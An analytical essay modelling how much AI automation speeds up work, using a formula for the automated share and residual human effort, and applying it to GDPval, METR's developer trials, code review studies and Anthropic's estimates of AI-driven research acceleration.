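Jones and Tonetti found a similar pattern in American economic history. They estimate that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. The exact figure deserves less confidence than the mechanism, because the paper is preliminary and they asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call heroic.

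### When both terms shrink together

S grows without bound only when people automate nearly everything and the automated steps take almost no time. The formula's denominator is the sum of 1 − f and f·r, neither of which can be negative, so it approaches zero only if both terms do. The first term approaches zero only as f approaches 1, and the second then approaches zero only if r does too.

A simple way to model this is to let r shrink in proportion to the remainder, so that r = k(1 − f) for some constant k. The formula becomes

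S = 1/((1 − f)(1 + k·f)).

With k at 1, S is 5.26 when f is 0.9, 50 when f is 0.99 and 500 when f is 0.999. Each tenfold cut in 1 − f makes the process about ten times faster, as it would if r were zero, but S is only about half as large as it would be in that case. With k at 5, S approaches about a sixth of what it would be if r were zero. If r stops falling at 0.02, S can't exceed 50, however little people still do themselves. This corresponds to Amdahl's conclusion that parallel and sequential speed have to improve by nearly the same amount.

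Several automated steps may need only one check, which is a plausible reason why r might fall as f rises. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) modelled processes in which an AI system performs several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist might let the system find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the report. Checking the report takes the same time whether the system or the data scientist found the data, so adding a step to the chain adds no checking.

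Suppose a project has a hundred steps of equal length, and each unbroken chain of AI steps needs one check, which takes 0.5% of the project's original effort. If people keep ten steps scattered through the project, the AI system works in eleven chains. Ignoring any other effort, the human steps take 10% of the original effort and the checks take 5.5%, for a speedup of about 6.5. If people keep only one step, in the middle, there are two chains and the speedup is 50. Automating that step too removes both the step and one of the checks.

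But one check remains, so r falls only to 0.005 and the speedup is limited to 200. A larger speedup would require people to check faster or stop checking.

Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that chains matter in practice. Among occupations with similar shares of steps that AI could help with, AI performed fewer steps where those steps were scattered through the workflow. This finding depends on how accurately a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. In the researchers' own model, longer chains save people time on checking, but the AI system is less likely to get every step right on a given attempt, so some of the time saved goes into further attempts.

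## What effort an automated step still takes

The checks and repeated attempts in these chains are both part of r, which we have so far treated as a single number. To estimate r for a real step, we add up the work people still do. They tell the AI system what they want, check what it produces, and do the step themselves if the result is no good.

### Specifying, checking and redoing

Let s be the effort of specifying the task and v the effort of checking the result, both as fractions of the step's baseline effort. (The small s has nothing to do with the speedup S.) Let p be the probability that the system succeeds. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, a success takes s + v and a failure takes s + v + 1, because the person has already written the instructions and checked the result before doing the whole step anyway. On average,

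r = s + v + (1 − p).

Suppose a step used to take 20 hours, and specifying it now takes one hour and checking it takes two, so s is 0.05 and v is 0.10. With p at 0.8, r is 0.35, or seven hours. With p at 0.95, r is 0.20, or four hours. Even a system that never failed would leave r at 0.15, or three hours. If such steps made up 90% of a project, the speedup would be 2.4, 3.6 and 4.3 in the three cases.

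When p is 0.8, redoing failures takes more effort than specifying and checking combined. When p is 0.95, redoing failures accounts for only a quarter of r, so a laboratory would gain more from quicker checks than from a more reliable system.

Automation saves effort only if r is below 1, which means that p must exceed s + v. In the example, the system only has to succeed more than 15% of the time, because a failure wastes three hours out of twenty. The requirement is much stricter when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If a reviewer has to repeat an analysis to trust it, v is close to 1 and even a system that always succeeds saves little or nothing.

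A person can also ask the system to try again. If every attempt needs new instructions and a new check, and has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts is 1/p and

r = (s + v)/p.

This gives 0.19 when p is 0.8 and 0.16 when p is 0.95. Retrying takes less effort than redoing the step by hand exactly when p exceeds s + v, the same condition as before. But a system that failed because the task was too hard will probably fail again, so the formula underestimates the effort that difficult steps take.

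*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied both formulas to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's draft, so v was 0.27. The model's working time added at most 0.01. A draft counted as a success if graders preferred it to a human expert's work.

| Model | p | r if the expert redoes failures | r if the expert keeps retrying |
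|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 1.15 | 2.18 |
| o4-mini | 0.291 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| o3 | 0.352 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.390 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o succeeded too rarely to justify the time spent on review, and retrying would have wasted more time. The other models saved some time, though o4-mini saved very little. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

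The estimates also depend on what counts as a failure. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If experts had to redo only the bad or catastrophic ones, r would be at most about 0.46. The speedup limit of 3.6 that Lijo calculated for GPT-5 assumes that failed drafts take no time to fix. If experts redo all of them completely, the speedup is 1.12.

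The GDPval calculation omits s because the tasks come with full instructions. In a separate test, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. People who save time by writing shorter instructions may therefore lose some of it through a lower p.

### Errors that pass the check

So far, the check has caught every failure. If it misses one, the step looks quicker because nobody redoes it, but somebody may have to deal with the error later. Let d be the share of failures that the check catches and c the later cost of a missed one, as a multiple of the step's baseline effort. Then

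r = s + v + (1 − p)(d + (1 − d)c).

If the 20-hour step has a p of 0.8 and the check catches three out of four failures, people redo it 15% of the time. Timing the step alone would then give an r of 0.30, lower than the 0.35 with a perfect check. If each missed failure later adds five times the baseline effort, the true r is 0.55.

Anyone who doesn't know c can instead calculate the value at which automation stops saving time, which Lijo calls the break-even defect cost. In this example, automation appears to save 14 hours per step, and one step in twenty contains a missed failure. Automation therefore saves time overall only if each missed failure wastes less than 280 hours. For a fair comparison, only errors beyond those people would have made without AI should count.

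Lijo applied this test to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The measured times alone give an r of 0.69, but if fixing a wrong answer took more than about 47 minutes, using GPT-4 took longer overall.

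Lijo modelled how much less checking a more reliable system should need. A person searches a draft for an error and takes five minutes on average to find one if there is one. An error takes ten minutes to repair if the person finds it, and wastes ten hours if it gets through. The best checking time is about 12 minutes for a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The more reliable system therefore saves checking time but leaves errors in the same share of finished drafts, about 0.85%, because the person checks each draft less.

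Below an error rate of 0.85%, checking is no longer worthwhile in this model, and v falls to zero. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, people would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

People who stop checking too early get a misleadingly low r. Lijo showed this with an AI reviewer that could look up the nine figures behind a draft financial brief. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true rate was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures than when it knew the true rate. Errors remained in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Using the times Lijo had assigned to checking and later work, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. The experiment used one AI model with those times written into its instructions, so it doesn't establish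 how people would behave.

### The Novelty Bottleneck

Whether r changes when people hand over longer tasks is a separate matter. Jacky Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck*, from March 2026, describes a model in which it stays the same. Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions, some of them novel, meaning that the AI system can't predict what the person wants. The human effort has four parts:

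- **Specification:** telling the system what it cannot guess, which takes effort for every novel decision.
- **Verification:** inspecting at least a fixed fraction of the output.
- **Correction:** fixing mistakes, which become more numerous as the task gets longer.
- **Decomposition:** breaking the task into pieces that the system can handle.

Each part grows in proportion to the size of the task, so their sum does too. If people hand over the whole task, and each decision used to take one unit of effort, r is the human effort each decision still takes. A better system lowers r, but a task twice as long still takes people twice as much effort. In Liang's terms, better systems improve the coefficient but leave the exponent unchanged.

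A system that gets each decision right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting a hundred decisions in a row right. If a person wants at least an 80% chance that the work since the last check is free of errors, they must check every 22 decisions. If the system is right 95% of the time, they must check every four. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% therefore reduces the number of checks from 25 per hundred decisions to about five, but the number of checks still grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

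Liang states five assumptions and considers what would happen if each failed:

- *Decisions are independent, and each needs about the same amount of instruction.* In many tasks, one high-level instruction settles a lot of smaller decisions. This could reduce the effort considerably, and human effort might then grow somewhat more slowly than the task.
- *Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant.* In reality, a system might guess right 70% of the time. Liang argues that effort would still be proportional to task size as long as each decision has some chance of needing a person.
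- *Checking requires inspection.* Automated tests or formal proofs could make the human effort of checking independent of the task's size. People would still have to specify the novel decisions.
- *People know what they want before they start.* In exploratory work they often find out along the way, which keeps them more involved. A system that pursued its own goals would need no instructions, but Liang leaves that case out of the model.
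- *The system does not learn during the task.* If it did, each instruction could save later ones, and the effort of specifying might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size.

Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of its last assumption, although no system at the time could learn in this way. As an exception to the model, human effort need not grow with the task when somebody can state the goal completely and a machine can measure success, as in a search for the best training settings. Liang claims that such tasks are rarer than people who write about AI tend to assume.

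The proportionality follows from the assumptions, and Liang calls deriving it "essentially bookkeeping". Liang thinks the sharp break between proportional and constant effort is the model's prediction that is most likely to be wrong.

Liang also ran simulations, but Liang chose all the inputs, so the results illustrate the model and do not measure real work. In one case, 30% of decisions are novel, and the system gets 95% of the routine decisions and 30% of the novel ones right. Specifying takes 0.30 per decision, checking 0.05 and corrections 0.49, so r is 0.84. With a more capable system that corrects most of its own mistakes, r falls to 0.36, of which 0.30 is still specification. With the weaker system and 80% novel decisions, r is almost 2. Anyone can calculate these results by hand from the inputs. Effort grew in proportion to task size in every simulation because the program gave each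 decision the same average effort, and Liang says that the simulations do not prove the model.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR has tried twice to measure how much time AI saves in real programming work. For the first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 bugs and features they wanted to work on, taking about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI, with equal odds, on nearly all of the tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

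The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

This corresponds to an r of about 1.19 for a task as a whole. The parts that developers gave to AI must have had a higher r on average, because developers did some of the work by hand. If AI handled half of the baseline effort and the other half took as long as before, r for the AI half was 1.38.

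The 19% describes the typical task, but r compares total effort, so long tasks should count for more. When Lijo reanalysed the same data with that weighting, tasks with AI took 24% more hours, with an interval from almost zero to 53%. The effect also varied between tasks, which an average doesn't show. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so the data show only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of tasks.

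Liang attributes the slowdown to novelty, since the developers knew much about their projects that the AI system didn't. This is plausible, but Liang didn't measure how novel the tasks were, so the trial doesn't test the model. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not carry over to other kinds of work or to later systems. It shows how tools from the first half of 2025 affected the work of people who knew their code extremely well.

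METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures give r values of 0.82 and 0.96, but both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

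METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. For such tasks r is 0.1, and leaving them out makes the average r too high. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

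Some participants did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped up its developers more than it had measured, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

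### Who does the checking

METR's developers timed their own work, so their times left out the hours colleagues spent reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, but the paper's main estimate is that AI caused only about a 1.5-fold increase.

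The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. Anthropic also found that human review had become a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

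AI-written code took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Suppose a change used to take three days to write and two to get through review, and AI cuts the writing time to a tenth. If review takes 20% longer because AI wrote the code, the extra 0.4 days count toward r, which rises from 0.1 (0.3 of the original three days) to 0.23 (0.7 of the three).

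That calculation gives r in calendar time, because the 20% is a difference in elapsed time. Elapsed time includes any hours after the first review when nobody was working on the pull request, so the 20% doesn't measure how much labour the check takes. The company also didn't assign AI to pull requests at random, and harder changes might be slower to review whoever writes them.

The shift to automated review nominally reduces v, but r has fallen as much only if few additional errors get through. The share of pull requests that developers merged and the share they later reversed both stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and any damage to the code's maintainability. They studied one company with generous AI budgets and regard its productivity gains as closer to an upper bound than to an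 industry average.

Evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests with and without traces of AI use in the repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, so it may come from differences between contributors more than from AI use itself. The comparison also counts a quick approval the same as a careful reading, so it can't give a value for v.

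### How often people have to step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

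A success with help falls between the two outcomes in the simple formula, where a person either accepts the result or redoes everything. r depends heavily on how long the interventions took, which OpenAI did not say. If people stepped in on half of the successful six-hour tasks for five minutes each time, the interventions would add less than 0.01 to r for those tasks. At two hours each time, they would add 0.17. The figure also leaves out the time people spent writing instructions, checking results that needed no correction and dealing with failed tasks.

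OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, but r could still be the same for those tasks. If people had to step in once every ten hours of work on average, a long task would be more likely than a short one to need at least one intervention, even with the same human effort per hour of work. To tell whether r rises with task length, OpenAI would have to record the minutes people spend on each task.

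## Estimating how much of AI research is automated

Anyone who has measured a speedup and has an estimate of r can run the formula backwards to find f. A process that runs S times as fast has lost a fraction 1 − 1/S of its baseline effort. Automation saves f(1 − r), so

f = (1 − 1/S)/(1 − r).

A twofold speedup means the work takes half its baseline effort. If the automated steps now take no effort, they must have made up half the original work, so f is 0.50. If they still take a tenth of their old effort, f is 0.56, because saving the same amount requires automating more of the work.

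| Speedup S | f if r = 0 | f if r = 0.1 | f if r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | impossible |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | impossible |

The column for r = 0 gives the smallest f that could produce each speedup. The last column uses the r from the earlier example of a system that succeeds four times out of five and leaves its failures to people. With that r, full automation gives a speedup of only 2.9, so a laboratory that reported the same r and a fourfold speedup would have to be wrong about one of them.

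When S is large, an error in it changes f only slightly. If r is 0, mistaking a tenfold speedup for a twentyfold one moves f from 0.90 to 0.95. But the error matters if somebody uses that f to predict what a better AI system would achieve.

Finding a trustworthy value for S is the harder problem. AI companies more often publish figures that only resemble f or S, and Anthropic has published the most.

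### Why a share of code is not f

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Coding is only part of research, so using 0.8 as f would overstate the maximum speedup, putting it at five. If coding took 30% of the baseline effort, a figure chosen only for illustration, automating 80% of it would give an f of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and S could be at most 1/0.76, or 1.32. If coding took half the effort, f would be 0.40 and S could be at most 1.67.

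Even these numbers rest on the doubtful assumption that 80% of lines means 80% of the old coding effort. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the typical engineer's eightfold output and the engineer wrote the rest by hand, the handwritten part alone would be 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. More likely, much of the remaining fifth isn't handwritten. Anthropic says that it includes automatically generated code, and that its method fails to attribute some of Claude's lines to Claude. In either case, the share of lines doesn't measure how much of the old coding effort has disappeared.

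The eightfold figure may overstate the increase in useful code because, as Kwa points out, AI systems may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude's code is equally wordy, Anthropic's engineers produce 4.4 times as much useful code as before, not eight times. Kwa calls the 1.8 estimate sketchy and doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and reached eight times by the second quarter of 2026.

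People also produce code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the fixes would not otherwise have been made, so those four years were not part of any project's baseline effort, and counting them as time saved would make S too high.

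The gap between code and finished software also appears in Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026), who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. The formula can account for this difference. If the coding for a release takes 1/2.8 of its old time, r is 0.36, and a speedup of 1.3 implies that coding was about 36% of the baseline effort. That share is believable, but it can't be used to test the formula because it was calculated from it. The 180% is also the top of a range, and a smaller increase in activity would imply a larger share.

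The formula doesn't explain why activity grew so much more than releases. If each release still needed the same amount of code, developers would have moved their spare hours to the other steps, and coding activity would have risen by 30%, the same as releases. But by the highest estimate, activity per release more than doubled. Some of the additional code may have made releases better, and some may never have been released.

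The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Kwa shows that if coding took half of researchers' time, and research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, instantaneous coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that the proportions have changed, the new lines do less than the old ones, or both.

### What happens to code review

More code means more to review. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent 10% of the working day reviewing code. If each line still took as long to review, eight times as much code would take up 80% of the day. Ten times as much would fill the whole day, so no coding tool could raise the amount of reviewed code beyond that.

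Human review is a bottleneck at Anthropic and limits how much automation can speed up the work, which the company calls a signature of Amdahl's law. The company noticed the same problem outside engineering, where staff working with Claude now come up with far more ideas, projects and tools than anyone has time to pursue. Choosing among them, like reviewing code, takes up a larger part of the day as other work gets faster.

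Anthropic has also begun to automate review. A version of Claude now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. When the company ran this tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, which suggests that automated review is a useful addition to human review. The result doesn't show that the tool could replace human reviewers, because the test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch the tool would miss.

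### Building f up from a list of tasks

Without a measured S, the only way to estimate f is to add up, task by task, the work that AI has taken over. Epoch AI designed its list of more than sixty AI research tasks partly for this purpose. Forecasters usually extrapolate easily measured quantities, such as computing power or benchmark scores, and a task list shows which parts of the job a rising score does and doesn't cover.

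The list breaks the six categories into more specific tasks. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large computer clusters working and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to try a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

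Epoch AI also rated how far current systems automate each task:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
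| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

These ratings are quite subjective, as Epoch AI admits, and estimating f from them requires weighting each task by its share of the baseline effort. If AI took over 45 of 60 tasks, but those tasks took only 30% of the baseline effort, f would be 0.3, not 0.75.

Weights from before researchers had AI are becoming harder to collect, because people who use it every day can only record how they work now. The tasks may also change. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might never need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share them in other ways. The effort that once went into those memos would still belong in the baseline, with an r of 0, and leaving it out would understate the saving.

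### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its own research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed reporting such figures regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4 on the scale, at which a person still supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

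Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Models can rate far more work than people could read. But the index would be too high if the models overestimated Claude's contribution, and outsiders can't check the records.

The 26% isn't f either, because the scale records how independently Claude works and not how much effort it saves. Suppose, for illustration, that 26% of the baseline effort is in work that Claude leads, 64% in work where it collaborates and 10% in the rest. Let r be 0.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, with no saving on the rest. The new total is

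0.26 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.10 = 0.536,

which gives a speedup of 1.87. If collaboration saved only a tenth of the effort, so that r for that group was 0.9, the speedup would be 1.37. The index would be the same in both cases. Most of the difference comes from the work that Claude doesn't lead, which the headline figure leaves out.

The calculation also assumes that the percentages are shares of baseline effort. If they were shares of today's working hours, as g is, the speedup with r at 0.2 and 0.6 would be 2.47 rather than 1.87.

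### Asking the people who do the work

A survey avoids the problem of weights by asking staff how much faster they work with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI. The question concerned the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. If four were the true speedup, f would be at least 0.75.

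Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and the developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Ryan Greenblatt wrote *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, and that well-informed employees would put the speedup closer to 1.5 than to four. A speedup of 1.55 needs an f of only 0.35 if r is 0. Greenblatt said that if the fourfold figure turned out to be right, his median forecast for fully automated coding would move from four years away to about 1.3.

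Part of the disagreement is about what respondents had in mind. Greenblatt distinguished several things that "four times as productive" could mean:

- The company would do equally well if it had no AI but all its employees worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. He called this serial labor acceleration.
- The company would do equally well if it had no AI but four times as many employees. This is worth much less, because four people can't finish one person's project in a quarter of the time.
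- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last of these is the easiest to imagine, but it weights each task by how much of it people do now. The result can therefore be much higher than the speedup for the work they used to do, as it was for METR's engineer who writes documents and code.

Serial labor acceleration isn't a perfect measure either. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post noted that even very fast people without AI would write less code than ordinary people with it, because writing by hand would still take them more effort. They would use their speed for other kinds of work, so the measure compares two companies that do different things.

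Other readers of the post used Amdahl's argument. If a model makes the slowest part of the work four times as fast, the organisation speeds up only until the next slowest part limits it. Many employees could then truthfully report a fourfold gain while the company barely sped up. The same can happen within one person's job. Someone who has just received a new model tends to think of the tasks that used to fill the day and are now quick, and hasn't yet noticed which tasks have taken their place.

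Several replies questioned whether the slow parts are true bottlenecks. A company can move people to those parts, and some of the work it did may have been useful at the old speeds without being required for each project. Another participant agreed with the bottleneck argument but doubted that it was the main reason the true figure was below four. The disagreement is about how easily research can be reorganized, which a survey of individual productivity can't settle.

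One reader objected to the demand for better evidence. He or she suspected that convincing data would reveal too much about how Anthropic works, and that sceptics would not believe a later claim either. The reply was that surveys aren't the only source, since outsiders can talk to employees and use the models themselves. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent on it. He would also rather hear from a few employees who understand the different definitions than from a representative sample.

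Anthropic's other polls drew similar criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate into an equal speedup for the company. If the factor of 12 were S, f would have to be at least 0.92. Even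 with every step automated, r could be no more than 0.083, or five minutes of human effort for each hour the work used to take.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up the company's progress as a whole, and these figures are much lower than the fourfold gain its staff reported. The company wrote in the system card released with Mythos Preview in April 2026 that the effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace.

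The two claims are compatible because research also needs computing power. In Greenblatt's model, the pace of research is proportional to

(labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If both grow fourfold, research goes four times as fast. If only the researchers get faster, it goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research does not speed up directly. Progress then goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 times as fast, which he puts at about 1.75. So the survey could be exactly right without progress having doubled. In this model, doubling it would take a labour speedup of about 5.3.

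The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that the labour exponent is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. The same fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1, respectively, and the higher figure would contradict Anthropic's statement.

The code figures fit too. Eight times as much code, divided by 1.8 for wordiness, is 4.4 times as much useful code. If coding took half the baseline effort and useful code now takes 1/4.4 as long to write, researchers work 1.6 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that makes research 1.3 times as fast and AI progress 1.2 times as fast. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the researchers' speedup instead, AI progress would be 1.4 times as fast. The calculation doesn't use Claude's share of merged lines.

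In August, when Claude led 26% of the research, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That agrees with the speedups of 1.37 and 1.87 in the index's two illustrations, although other values of r would have given speedups above two. The estimates then rose. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Infobae gives 1.7 for the later model Haiku 5.5.

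The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also thought Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

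METR's estimate depends a lot on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's central figure is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

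If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. With S = 1.8, the formula gives an f of at least 0.44, but this would be a share of everything that progress depends on, including computing power. To find the share of human work, one first has to undo Greenblatt's conversion. Progress at 1.8 times the old pace corresponds to research at 2.2 times the old pace and researchers working 4.2 times as fast, which requires an f of at least 0.76. With his other two exponents, the minimum would be 0.68 or 0.93.

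All these values also exclude the help researchers already had from AI before October 2025, because METR used that period as its baseline. The share automated would be higher if measured from before researchers had any help from AI.

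## Substitution, reallocation and parallel work

All these estimates of f assume that people keep doing the same steps in the same proportions, one after another. In practice, researchers do more of whatever has become quick, replace some kinds of work with others, work alongside colleagues and use better tools to attempt more. Most of these changes make the true gain larger than the formula gives, but parallel work can make it larger or smaller.

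### Doing more of what has become cheap

Suppose researchers spend 10% of their time reading earlier papers, and AI makes the reading a hundred times faster. If they read the same amount as before, the formula gives a speedup of about 1.11, almost the same as if reading took no time. But they had stopped at 10% because another hour of reading was worth no more than another hour of other work. Now that an hour covers a hundred times as much, they will review the literature far more thoroughly. This benefits the project, so the total gain exceeds 11%, though perhaps not by much, because the hundredth paper on a subject usually adds less than the tenth.

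When AI halved the time that the engineer who writes documents and pull requests needed for a pull request, the speedup was 1.33 for the old mix of tasks and 1.5 for the new one. The gain in value lies between these two figures if the engineer chose the best mix both before and after the change, and if doubling the output of every task doubles the total value.

The gain can be much larger when one kind of work can replace another completely. Suppose a laboratory divides its researchers equally between two lines of research that contribute equally to better AI systems. AI makes the first line 30 times faster and doesn't help with the second. If the laboratory has to advance both lines equally, f is 0.5, r is 1/30 and the speedup is 1.94. But if progress on either line is equally useful, the laboratory can move everyone to the fast line and make 30 times as much progress.

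In practice, the fast line would begin to run out of good ideas. If progress on each line grows only with the square root of the work done on it, the laboratory should put 97% of its researchers on the fast line, which raises total progress 3.9-fold. That is far less than 30-fold, but well above the 1.39-fold increase from advancing both lines equally under the same diminishing returns.

Reallocation increases the real gain, but it also makes measured time savings overstate that gain. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken them without AI, and treated the result as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked survey respondents separately about the speed and the value of their work.

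### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one kind of work can replace another. If the time needed for each coding task falls by 1% relative to other work, researchers do about σ% more coding relative to other work. When σ is 0, they do coding and other work in the same proportions as before. When σ is 1, they spend the same share of their time on coding and get more of it done, as METR's engineer did with pull requests. They shift time towards coding if σ is above 1 and away from it if σ is below 1, because in the second case the extra coding takes less time than the speedup saves.

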